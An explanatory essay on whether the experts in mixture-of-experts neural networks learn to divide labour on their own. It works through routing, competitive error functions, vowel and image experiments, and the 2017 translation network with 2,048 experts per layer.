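# Division of labour among experts in neural networks trained on a single task such as translation

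## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets them by running the program on examples and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Most networks, called dense networks, use all their parameters on every input. Others contain a set of smaller networks of the same design, called experts, and use only some of them on each input. Another trained component, the router, scores the experts for each input and picks which ones to use. Engineers like this arrangement mainly because it lets a network have far more parameters than it uses on each input. It also raises the question of whether training alone leads the experts to do different work.

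The claim is that a network trained on one task as a whole can learn to divide the work among its parts without being told how. Eric Drexler made this claim about AI systems in general in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), writing that systems trained on "seemingly indivisible tasks" can "spontaneously divide labor" among expert components. His example was a translation network from 2017. The strength of the claim depends on what "indivisible" and "spontaneously" mean, and translation is a good task for examining both terms.

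### How a network learns to translate

A translation network is trained on a large collection of sentence pairs, each a sentence in one language with a human translation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind Drexler's example, used 36 million pairs for English to French and 5 million for English to German. Software first cuts the sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The paper used a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, shared between the two languages, so that the network could build rare words from more common pieces.

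The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each token of the source sentence into a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents the token. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's hidden states and the tokens produced so far to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary.

Suppose the human translation of "the cat sleeps" is "le chat dort", and the decoder gives "le" a probability of 1/2, "chat" 1/4 and "dort" 1/2. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the errors here are 1, 2 and 1 bits, which add up to 4 bits for the sentence. The training procedure works backwards from this single number to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered it, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Then it goes on to the next batch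 of sentences.

Perplexity converts the average error per token into a number of equally likely choices. Four bits over three tokens is 1.33 bits per token, and 2 to the power 1.33 is about 2.5, so the decoder was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only between systems that split text into tokens in the same way. BLEU scores finished translations. It counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, penalises output that is too short, and reports the result on a scale up to 100. Both measures reflect the performance of the whole network, so neither can show what each part contributed.

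The task is indivisible in that the network has one objective, no label in the training data marks a subtask such as finding the subject of the sentence, and no part of the network has a target of its own. But the material does divide into different problems, which is why the word "seemingly" in Drexler's phrase is important. To get from "the white cat" to "le chat blanc", the network needs a masculine article and a change of word order. To translate "bank", it needs to decide between "banque" and "rive", and knowing where French puts its adjectives doesn't help with that. Such differences within the material may be necessary for any division of labour to appear. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation emerged in small artificial networks only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable.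 If translation is similar, a division of labour among experts depends partly on the structure of language.

### What the designer supplies and what training supplies

A mixture-of-experts layer consists of a set of experts and a router, trained together with the rest of the network. In the design of Shazeer and colleagues, the layer turns a token's hidden state x into the output

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

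where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of trainable weights to get one score per expert, and adds some random noise. In top-k routing it then keeps the k highest scores and sets every other weight to zero, so that the remaining experts need no computation. Experts and router all learn from the same error on the output.

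Much of the division is in place before training starts. The designer chooses to use separate experts, sets their number, and limits each token to a few of them. The designer usually also adds load balancing, a training rule that pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

Shazeer and colleagues observed that, without load balancing, the router tends to concentrate work on the same few experts, because the experts it selects most often train faster and are then selected even more. They tested this in a 256-expert network that predicts English text. With no balancing rule, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. With any of the balancing rules they tried, the busiest expert carried at most about 1.5 times the average load and perplexity was between 35.6 and 35.7.

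Training determines which tokens go to which expert and what each expert computes. The balancing rule doesn't mention nouns or verbs, and any even split would satisfy it. An earlier design also included a term that rewarded the router for varying its choices, but Shazeer and colleagues left it out because, in their experiments, the choices diversified as the experts specialised. "Spontaneous" seems a fair word for how the work divides. It is less fair for the fact that the work divides at all, since a layer with several experts, equal loads and a limit of k experts per token has to split the tokens somehow.

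The way tokens are divided among experts may depend less on the experts themselves than it appears to. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that because the router is a linear map, similarity between tokens' hidden states is enough to explain why they use similar experts. On that account, the earlier layers have done most of the sorting before a token reaches the router.

### Three different claims

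The claim that experts divide the labour can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for the weakest as evidence for the strongest.

Routing specialisation means that an expert receives some kinds of input more often than its share of all inputs would predict. Logging the router's choices is enough to check for it. But an expert could receive most of the nouns and still output almost a vector of zeros. The routing would then be specialised, yet the translations would be much the same without the expert, because networks of this kind usually have a connection that carries the hidden state around the layer unchanged. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that when the router selects an expert in a large language model, this only gives the expert an opportunity to process the token. To find the inputs on which an expert is active, they multiply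 the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector.

Functional specialisation means that removing or changing a part of the network harms one kind of work more than others. Herbst and colleagues use the same term differently, for the words that an expert's output makes more probable, which describes what the expert contributes but not what would go wrong without it. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a related notion, "local specialization", which also requires that the subtasks be comprehensible to people. This is a substantial requirement, because a network might divide its work cleanly in ways that nobody has a name for.

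Modularity is the strongest of the three. It means that the parts depend on one another so little that one can describe, remove or replace each on its own. Suppose an expert makes French adjectives agree with their nouns, as in "petit" or "petite". If removing it increases agreement errors but leaves word order and word choice unchanged, the expert is functionally specialised. But it still depends on an earlier layer that encodes the noun's gender in the adjective's hidden state, in a format that arose when the layers trained together. An equally good agreement expert from another translation network would probably fail in its place, because that network used a different format.

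Building a network from separate parts does not prove that they divide the labour, either. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the work on small networks, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves could divide the labour perfectly if each recognised its own digit and passed on a single bit indicating whether it was odd or even. Béna and Goodman then varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000.

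On two of their three measures, functional specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. The third measure rose earlier but stayed low until the figure fell to about 11%. A network with roughly 18% of the connections showed little or no functional specialisation, even though it scores 0.35 out of a maximum of 0.5 on a standard measure of how modular the wiring is. It is hard to say in advance which end of this scale experts within one layer resemble. They have no direct connections, which suggests the sparse end, but they read from and write to a shared hidden state. In the translation networks of Shazeer and colleagues that state is 512 numbers wide, a much broader channel than one bit.

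### A worked example, and why it is weak evidence

Most evidence about experts starts from a table of which expert received each token. Suppose 1,000 tokens pass through a layer with four experts, and each token goes to one expert. Half the tokens are nouns and half are function words, which are grammatical words such as "the" and "of".

| Expert | Nouns | Function words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
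| 1 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 3 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing the expert reveals about the type of word. Without knowing the expert, the two types are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the expert is known, the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and the uncertainty falls to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.28 bits. A perfect split would give 1 bit. Random routing would give 0 bits in the long run, but with only 1,000 tokens it would give about 0.002 bits on average by chance.

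So 0.28 bits is well over a hundred times the level of chance. Suppose that the function words in the sample are ten different words that occur 50 times each, while the 500 nouns occur once each. (Real text is a bit like this, with a few very frequent function words and a long tail of nouns.) Each function word is assigned once, at random, to an expert, and the nouns fill the remaining places until every expert has 250 tokens. If two experts get four function words each and the others get one each, the result is the same table and the same 0.28 bits. That split is unlikely, but the most likely one, four, three, two and one, still gives 0.15 bits, some seventy times the level of chance. The assignment ignored grammar, so a score far above chance is not by itself evidence that the experts have learned grammatical categories. If the nouns were assigned at random in the same way, every word would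 always go to the same expert, which is the strongest possible link between experts and individual words.

If each word were assigned to fixed experts, its routing would not change with context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that identical tokens went through 86% different experts depending on the meaning of the surrounding text, which rules out a fixed assignment. This is only evidence of routing specialisation, because it shows where tokens go.

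A real division of labour may also not show up in the table. A router might group tokens by the processing they need rather than by categories of input such as nouns and function words, and the mutual information with word type could then be close to zero. Which of these two principles experts follow was still an open question in *RouterInterp* (2026).

### The tests

Four tests do better than the bare table.

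- Comparison with a random baseline. The link between experts and inputs should be stronger than the same measure gives for a random assignment. Shuffling tokens one by one is the easy version, and the lottery over words is a harder one. The baseline should also match the number of tokens, as the one in Herbst and colleagues does, because an expert with few tokens can look specialised by luck.
- Ablation, which means switching a part off to see what the network can no longer do. The fair version hands the expert's tokens to a substitute. Tokens that lose their processing altogether will suffer even if any other expert could have served them equally well.
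- Repetition from a new random start. The numbering of the experts will change, so the thing to look for is whether the same lines of division come back.
- Separability. Removing one part should harm one function and spare another, and removing a second part should do the reverse. Better still, one should be able to replace a part or use it elsewhere.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, apply versions of most of these to a task that has the advantage over translation of known subtasks. Their small networks add 7 to a three-digit number, digit by digit, and each position requires one of three operations: add 7, add 1 for a carry, or copy the digit. The layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. They found a normalised mutual information (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) of 0.28 between expert and operation, against 0.0008 under simulated random routing.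 This figure is on a different scale from the 0.28 bits above, and the match is a coincidence.

Ablation supported the result. Switching off the expert that received most of the add-7 tokens cut accuracy on that operation by 38 percentage points and on the add-1 operation by 6, though part of that gap is bound to appear unless the tokens were sent to another expert. The result varied widely between runs. Over five random starts, the standard deviation of the mutual information was 0.20, nearly as large as the average. In one run a single expert took 88% of the add-7 tokens, while in others the routing was much more diffuse. Smithline and Mascioli call the division of labour a tendency that depends on the starting values and not a robust property of such networks. On a second task, addition modulo 113, which has no separate operations of this kind, routing did not correlate with the structure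 of the input. They also froze the router at its random starting weights, and the networks still learned to add 7 with 100% accuracy, so the task did not require a learned division of labour.

The double dissociation in the last test comes from neuroscience, where damage to one region impairs one ability but not a second, and damage to another region impairs the second but not the first. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses it as the criterion for modularity and treats selective responses, the counterpart of the routing table, as only a proxy. This criterion is looser than replaceability, because the French agreement expert could meet it and still be useless in another network.

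Whether a test finds separate functions can depend on which parts of the network it switches off. In one kind of small network trained on eleven cognitive tasks, switching off sets of neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00 for a pair of unrelated tasks. Switching off directions in the hidden state, after a linear transformation chosen to separate the two tasks, gave 0.47. Failing to separate two tasks by switching off neurons is therefore only weak evidence that their computations are inseparable. Experts pose a slightly different problem because the designer sets their boundaries before training, so a network could contain two cleanly separable functions and spread both across every expert.

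## Competing networks and split image networks, 1989 to 2013

In the primate visual system, one pathway through the cortex identifies objects and another processes spatial information. In *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) looked for a computational advantage in this separation. They built small networks that had to identify a shape and its location in a grid at the same time. The networks had hidden units, which compute intermediate results between the inputs and outputs. In some networks every hidden unit fed all the outputs, while in others one group of hidden units fed only the outputs for identity and a second group fed only the outputs for location.

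Splitting improved performance only under some circumstances. Where both groups had enough units, the split networks developed more efficient internal representations. Researchers still disagree about whether this amounts to a general case for modules. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, treated splitting as a clear advantage and found that this advantage could cause modularity to evolve in simulations, but his *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* reports that in many cases the most efficient designs are non-modular. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, found that modules supporting complex behaviour formed within a single network only when the input was low-dimensional (roughly, when a few numbers can describe it).

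Rueckl and colleagues specified the division of labour themselves. They set two tasks with separate outputs and decided which hidden units served which task.

### Networks that compete for two tasks

Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) trained several networks and a router on the same two tasks, and let training determine how the networks divided the work. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* (Jacobs and Jordan, 1991) describes a revised version. One of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina, with a signal specifying whether to identify the object or its place. Three networks received both the image and the signal. Unlike the experts in later systems, they differed in design: one had 36 hidden units, one had 18 and one had none. The network without hidden units could only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which is enough to solve the location task.

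In every simulation, the network without hidden units learned the location task and a larger network learned the identity task, which is the allocation that best fits their structures. One of the larger networks could have learned both tasks, or the two larger networks could have learned one each, leaving the simplest network unused.

This is weaker evidence of spontaneous division than it looks, because the experimenters built two separable tasks into the problem and gave the router only a signal identifying the task. The router could therefore produce just two sets of weights, one per task, and could not divide the images in any other way. The setup left open whether one network would learn both tasks and, if not, which network would learn which task.

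In their second experiment, which left more of the division of labour to training, a simulated robot arm had to follow a path while carrying payloads of different mass. The router received a label for each payload, such as "A" or "B", but not its mass. The system had six experts and learned significantly faster than a single network. After training, different experts controlled the arm for light, medium and heavy payloads. The experimenters had again supplied the labels, but the system learned to group the payloads by mass.

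### Cooperative and competitive errors

Researchers used several networks to avoid interference. If one network learns different subtasks on different occasions, the parameter changes for one subtask can undo what it has learned for another. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) wanted to confine each change to the few experts that deal with the current case. They argued that the usual error function works against this.

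Take a single training case with target d. Expert i gives the output oᵢ, and the router gives it the weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The earlier systems blended the outputs and measured the error of the blend:

error = (d − p₁o₁ − p₂o₂ − … − pₙoₙ)²

(For outputs that consist of several numbers, the square becomes a squared distance.) To reduce this error, each expert has to correct the error that remains after the others' outputs are combined. When one expert changes, the remaining error changes, and so does the direction in which all the others should adjust. Jacobs and colleagues observed that this coupling makes the experts cooperate and tends to produce solutions in which many experts work on every case.

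Their remedy was to treat the router's weights as probabilities of choosing one expert. The error then becomes the average of the experts' separate errors:

error = p₁(d − o₁)² + p₂(d − o₂)² + … + pₙ(d − oₙ)²

Now each expert has to produce the whole answer, and a change in one expert can no longer reverse the direction in which another should move. This function worked, but Jacobs and colleagues got better results with a third one:

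error = −ln[p₁ exp(−(d − o₁)²/2σ²) + … + pₙ exp(−(d − oₙ)²/2σ²)]

This formula is based on a guess about how the data arose, in which the router picks expert i with probability pᵢ and the target is that expert's output plus bell-shaped noise with variance σ². Apart from a constant factor, the bracket is the probability of the observed target, so lowering the error makes the training data more probable. Jacobs and colleagues fixed the variance at 1, while Jacobs and Jordan gave each expert its own variance.

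To see what the third function does to an expert, differentiate it with respect to that expert's output. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the bracket divided by the bracket, and only one term in the bracket contains oᵢ. What remains is an expert's share of the bracket, called its responsibility for the case:

hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−(d − oᵢ)²/2σ²) / [p₁ exp(−(d − o₁)²/2σ²) + … + pₙ exp(−(d − oₙ)²/2σ²)]

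The training procedure pushes the expert's output by an amount proportional to

hᵢ(d − oᵢ)/σ²

This is the expert's own error, scaled by its responsibility. The router computes a score for each expert and turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Differentiating through that step gives an update to expert i's score proportional to hᵢ − pᵢ, its responsibility minus its weight. Training therefore moves the router's weights towards the responsibilities, raising the weight of any expert that accounted for the target better than its weight implied.

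### One update, and what follows from it

Suppose the target is 1, two experts output 0.8 and 0.2, the router weights are equal and the variance is 0.1. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64. Dividing them by twice the variance gives 0.2 and 3.2, and the exponentials are exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and exp(−3.2) ≈ 0.04. Because the router weights are equal, dividing each exponential by their sum gives the responsibilities, about 0.95 and 0.05. The pushes are then 0.95 × 0.2/0.1 ≈ 1.9 for the better expert and 0.05 × 0.8/0.1 ≈ 0.4 for the worse one, a ratio of about five to one. The other error functions give different results for the same case.

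| Error function | Push on the expert at 0.8 | Push on the expert at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of separate errors | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Logarithmic, variance 1 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic, variance 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, since training can rescale a whole row. Training on the error of the blend pushes both experts equally. If the router's weights stay fixed, the outputs settle at 1.3 and 0.7, which makes the blend exactly right even though both experts are wrong. Training on the average of the experts' separate errors makes the worse expert learn faster, which closes the gap between them.

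The logarithmic function favours the better expert only if the variance is small enough relative to the errors. With equal router weights, the push is greatest for an error of one standard deviation and shrinks for larger ones. Jacobs and colleagues illustrated their rule with errors above 1, for which a variance of 1 is small enough. For the smaller errors in this example, a variance of 1 is too large, and the worse expert gets three times the push of the better one. Competition therefore depends on the variance, which either the designer or training has to get right.

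The router now raises the better expert's score by 0.45 and lowers the other's by the same amount, both multiplied by the size of the training step. Suppose that after many similar cases its weights for such inputs have reached 0.9 and 0.1. Even if the outputs were still 0.8 and 0.2, the better expert would get 45 times the push of the other. The worse expert practically stops learning from these cases, which protects what it has learned from other cases. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) describe an end state in which the router gives nearly all the weight to one expert on each case, and each expert can adapt to its own cases without interference.

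The same feedback can also leave one expert handling nearly all inputs. For example, the router may not yet distinguish a second kind of input from the first, so it gives the experts the same weights, 0.9 and 0.1. The target is again 1.

If the neglected expert has a large lead here, with 0.8 against 0.2, its responsibility is 0.69, far above its weight of 0.1. The router therefore starts to favour it for this kind of input, and the two experts come to specialise. If its lead is small, with 0.5 against 0.4, its responsibility is only 0.16. The router still shifts slightly towards it, but the favoured expert is updated about six times as strongly and soon overtakes it. The router then shifts back, and the favoured expert ends up with both kinds of input. An early advantage on one kind of input can thus spread to another, unless a different expert is already clearly better there or the router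 learns to tell the inputs apart in time.

Shazeer and colleagues later added load balancing to counter a similar concentration, but their 2017 layers did not use the competitive error. An expert inside a large network has no target of its own to compare its output with, so a responsibility in this sense cannot be computed. Their formula adds up weighted outputs, like the blend that Jacobs and colleagues had rejected, but it includes only k experts for each token.

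### The vowel experiments

Jacobs and colleagues tested the competitive error on recordings of 75 men, women and children saying words such as "heed" and "hid". The networks received two numbers for each recording, the first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract that differ from vowel to vowel. The task was to identify which of four vowels the speaker had said. In this data the vowels form two well-separated pairs, and the vowels within each pair overlap.

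Each expert could only divide the plane of the two formants with a straight line. Jacobs and colleagues compared systems of four or eight such experts with single networks of 6 or 12 hidden units, which had roughly as many parameters. They trained each system 25 times on 50 of the speakers, stopped training at a fixed level of error and tested it on the other 25 speakers.

All four kinds of system classified 88% of the training cases and 90% of the test cases correctly, so the division of labour did not improve accuracy on this task. The systems with four and eight experts did learn faster, needing on average 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for the single networks. This gain in speed may not be robust. An informal modern replication, *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, reproduced the division of the vowels but not the doubling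 of speed, although its experts did reach a higher average test accuracy than a single network of matching size.

Jacobs and colleagues also followed the experts' lines during training. At first the router weighted all experts equally, and every line moved towards the same compromise, the best single line for all four vowels. Then some experts happened to receive slightly more error from one pair than from the other, and the lines began to diverge. In the run they describe, one of eight experts separated the vowels of the first pair. Two others shared the second pair, with their lines meeting at an angle to follow a slightly curved boundary. The remaining five had no part in the result. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with weights of practically zero.

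Training divided the vowels between experts by pair, without labels for the pairs or instructions about which expert should learn which pair. But the experimenters had chosen four vowels that fall into two pairs and had made each expert too simple to solve the whole problem alone, so this division was close to the only good solution.

Nowlan and Hinton ran a better test on a harder version of the task, which used ten vowels from the same 75 speakers. Each expert had its own hidden units. With the two formants as the only input, the system of experts misclassified 13.9% of the training cases, against 21.8% for a single network. On speakers left out of training, the figures were 15.1% and 23.3%. In every run, a single expert handled all four front vowels, which are spoken with the tongue pushed forward. The back vowels also tended to be grouped together, but several experts shared them, and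 the division varied from run to run.

Nowlan and Hinton then changed the router's input. In one version, the router received only the speaker's identity, while the experts still received only the formants. The experts divided the work by speaker instead of by tongue position. The table gives the percentage of each group that went to each expert in a typical run.

| Expert | Men | Women | Children |
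|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 86.7 |

The identity code didn't include sex or age, so the network learned these categories during training, though only roughly. The router assigned no speakers to four of the original ten experts. It received only the speaker's identity, so it could not sort by vowel, just as the router in the what-and-where task could sort only by task. The designer's choice of router input determined what kind of division was possible. Later findings that experts divide text by syntax or by topic may also depend on what the router's input made easy to separate.

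Nowlan and Hinton did not see the unused experts as a problem. They thought the system did well on new speakers partly because it had lost surplus parameters. After training, it often had less than half as many effective parameters as the original. That view seems reasonable for a network with two inputs and ten classes, but an engineer who adds thousands of experts to increase a network's capacity wants them to be used.

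### Colour and shape in split image networks

The next well-known example came from work on image classification, not from interest in networks of competing experts. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network, later known as AlexNet, to assign photographs to 1,000 classes. They put half of the 60-million-parameter network on each of two graphics processors (GPUs), and in the early layers the halves could not communicate.

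The first layer of such a network consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide over the image and respond wherever it matches their pattern. AlexNet had 96 of them, 48 on each processor. Krizhevsky and colleagues noticed that the filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. This division recurred in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, though the processors could swap roles. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, each processor took input only from its own half of the previous layer, while the third layer drew on both halves.

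Unlike everything above, this network had one objective, classifying photographs, and no built-in subtasks. The experimenters split it to fit the hardware. The network also had no router. Both halves processed every image, so they did not compete for cases, and feedback between router and expert cannot explain the result. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) makes the same contrast with mixtures of experts, noting that AlexNet's halves specialised without routing or any kind of regularisation.

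Voss, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined how general the effect is in *Branch Specialization*. They define a branch as a part of a network that temporarily has no access to parallel computations, and call it specialised if features of one type cluster in it. The separation of colour from black-and-white edge filters reappeared when they retrained AlexNet. It also appeared in networks of other designs whose first layers they split in two, and when they trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the original images. This division recurs much more reliably when training starts afresh than Nowlan and Hinton's division of back vowels.

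Voss and colleagues suspected that the division of labour is so stable because the branches bring out a structure that also exists in undivided networks. They examined InceptionV1, another image network, whose first two filter layers have no branches. They measured the strengths of the connections between these layers, ignoring their sign, and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in which filters connect to which. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, whether the network had learned from ImageNet or from Places. The next strongest seemed to be spatial frequency, the fineness of the detail to which a filter responds.

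This suggested that if a network had four branches in its first layer, they should differ in frequency as well as in colour. Voss and colleagues built a small network of this kind, and its branches specialised in high-frequency black-and-white, medium-frequency mostly black-and-white, medium-frequency colour and low-frequency colour features. The prediction could have failed, though it was tested on only one network. On this account, the images and the processing they require determine how the features divide, and the designer's split only provides separate branches in which that division can appear.

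They offer an intuition, but no test, for how features settle into branches during training. The second layer of a branch can build only on features from the first layer of the same branch, and the first layer is most likely to develop features that the second can use. A slight early surplus of colour filters in one branch would then grow. Small differences also grow in the competition between experts, but here they grow through the connections within each branch.

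The evidence is more mixed deeper in the network. AlexNet's later layers are also split, and Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters there but found them hard to tell from noise. InceptionV1 has four branches in most of its layers, and the smallest is often highly specialised. In one layer, this branch has 32 of the 256 neurons but all nine of the detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. If the detectors were placed at random, the probability that all nine would land in this branch would be at most (1/8)⁹, less than one in a hundred million. In the next layer, the corresponding branch has 96 of the 480 neurons but all 30 of the features related to curves, and the probability of this happening by chance is below one in 10²⁰.

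These odds rule out a random scatter, but the design of the branches could still explain the pattern. The small branches also have the largest filters, 5 by 5 where their neighbours have 3 by 3 or 1 by 1, and a larger filter may be better for detecting curves. Voss and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, yet the curves are missing from the small branch of one layer and the colour detectors from the small branch of the other. Filter size alone would not predict this. The evidence from AlexNet is still cleaner, because its two halves have the same design.

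Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, reports the same kind of clustering in an image network with several parallel streams. These studies establish only where the features are. *Branch Specialization* contains no ablation, so it does not test for functional specialisation. A network that lost its colour half might compensate by using shape.

### Two layers of experts

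AlexNet, which had a single objective, had no router. The systems of 1991 did have one, but each of their experts gave a complete answer. Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, had already used competition to split the inputs into regions and then split those regions again. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, put the experts in successive layers of one network, each with its own router, so that an input passes through a combination of experts. With four experts in each of two layers, eight experts give 16 possible combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number.

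They trained such a network on handwritten digits, after shifting each digit by a random amount within the image. The experts used in the first layer came to depend on where the digit was, and those used in the second on which digit it was. The labels gave only the digit, so the network had to discount location to answer correctly. "What" and "where" had separated again, as in the task of Rueckl and colleagues, but this time the network was not trained to report "where", and the routers received no signal about which of the two mattered.

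Eigen and colleagues introduced one of the two factors, location, themselves. They shifted the digits at random, which made location independent of class. Factors are seldom so neatly separated in photographs or sentences. The result is also evidence only of routing specialisation. For a second data set, of speech sounds, they made the weaker claim that the network used different combinations of experts.

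## The 2017 translation network with 2,048 experts

In the 2013 stacked network of Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever, every expert processed every input, and the routers only weighted the outputs. This is practical with eight small experts. With thousands it would be pointless, because computing every output and then multiplying most of them by nearly zero takes as much computation as running a dense network of the same size. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, say that this computation limited the practicality of the 2013 design.

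Shazeer and colleagues wanted to add parameters without adding much computation. The number of parameters limits how much a network can absorb from its training data, but in a dense network each added parameter means more arithmetic on every token. Top-k routing lets the computer skip most of the experts. Earlier attempts at this approach had brought no large gains, which Shazeer and colleagues attributed partly to hardware and partly to data. Graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and they need large batches of inputs to run efficiently. The earlier work had also used datasets of at most 600,000 images, and Shazeer and colleagues doubted that the labels could train a network with millions of parameters, let alone billions.

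### How the router chooses

The layer's output is the weighted sum of expert outputs given earlier. For a token with hidden state x, the router computes the weights in four steps:

1. It multiplies x by a trainable matrix, which gives one score sᵢ for each expert.
2. It adds noise, so that the score becomes hᵢ = sᵢ + zᵢ ln(1 + exp(x·vᵢ)). Here zᵢ is a fresh random draw from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is a second set of trainable weights, which controls how much noise the score receives.
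3. It keeps the k highest noisy scores and replaces all others with minus infinity.
4. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every expert outside the top k gets a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, k is 2, and the noise is zero. The router keeps 2.0 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Without the cut in step 3, the weights would be 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, and all four experts would have to run.

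Now suppose the noise lowers the score of 1.0 to 0.7 and raises the score of 0.5 to 0.9. The expert that originally scored 0.5 replaces the one that scored 1.0 and receives a weight of 0.25. The noise therefore lets experts just below the cutoff occasionally process a token.

The router learns from the same error as the rest of the network. In the example without noise, raising the first expert's score slightly changes the layer's output, per unit of score, by

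G₁G₂(E₁ − E₂) ≈ 0.2 × (E₁ − E₂)

If moving the output away from E₂ and towards E₁ would have improved the translation, training raises E₁'s score and lowers E₂'s. The two experts that the router left out contributed nothing to the output, so the translation error changes neither their parameters nor their scores. One of them might have handled the token better, but the error can't raise its score until the noise lifts that expert into the top two.

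With this formula, k has to be at least 2. If only one score is kept, step 4 divides a number by itself, so the weight is always 1 and the router can't learn from the translation error. Fedus and colleagues report that later networks did well with a single expert per token. In their formula, the router computes weights over all the experts before selecting one, so the chosen expert's weight still depends on its score.

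### The translation network

Shazeer and colleagues started from GNMT, the translation network described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). GNMT consists mainly of LSTM layers, which process a sentence position by position and carry information forward. They reduced the number of LSTM layers from nine to three in the encoder and from eight to two in the decoder. They then inserted one mixture-of-experts layer in each half, between the second and third LSTM layers of the encoder and between the first and second of the decoder.

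Each of these two layers had its own 2,048 experts. An expert multiplies the 512 numbers of the hidden state by a matrix to get 2,048 intermediate values, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get 512 numbers again. The two matrices contain about 2.1 million parameters, so the 4,096 experts had 8.6 billion in total. That was nearly all of the network's 8.7 billion parameters, compared with 278 million in GNMT.

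Despite its size, the new network needed about 85 million multiply-and-add operations per position in the text, compared with GNMT's 214 million, because only about four experts per layer run at each position. The router chooses experts separately for each position, so one sentence can use dozens of them.

Shazeer and colleagues used two levels of routing to avoid computing 2,048 scores each time experts are chosen. A first router picks two groups of experts, and each chosen group's own router picks two experts within it. An expert's final weight is its group's weight multiplied by its weight within the group. For example, if the two groups get 0.73 and 0.27, and their routers split these 60 to 40 and 50 to 50, the four experts get about 0.44, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.14.

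### Better translations

The network with experts beat GNMT on both public data sets and on Google's own English–French data. "GNMT with RL" is GNMT after a further round of reinforcement learning.

| Test | Network | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 2,048 experts per layer | 40.56 | 2.63 |
| | GNMT | 39.22 | 2.79 |
| | GNMT with RL | 39.92 | 2.96 |
| English to German | 2,048 experts per layer | 26.03 | 4.64 |
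| | GNMT | 24.91 | 5.25 |
| | GNMT with RL | 24.66 | 8.08 |
| English to French, Google's data | 2,048 experts per layer | 36.57 | 2.69 |
| | GNMT | 35.56 | 2.87 |

On Google's data, the network with experts trained for one day and GNMT for six.

The gain of 1.34 BLEU points looks too large to be luck, although Shazeer and colleagues report only one score for each setting. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, eight GNMT networks for English to French averaged 38.95 and the best scored 39.37, so a lucky run added roughly 0.4 points. Combining eight networks into one system raised the score to 40.35 for French and 26.20 for German, which is about what the single network with experts achieved.

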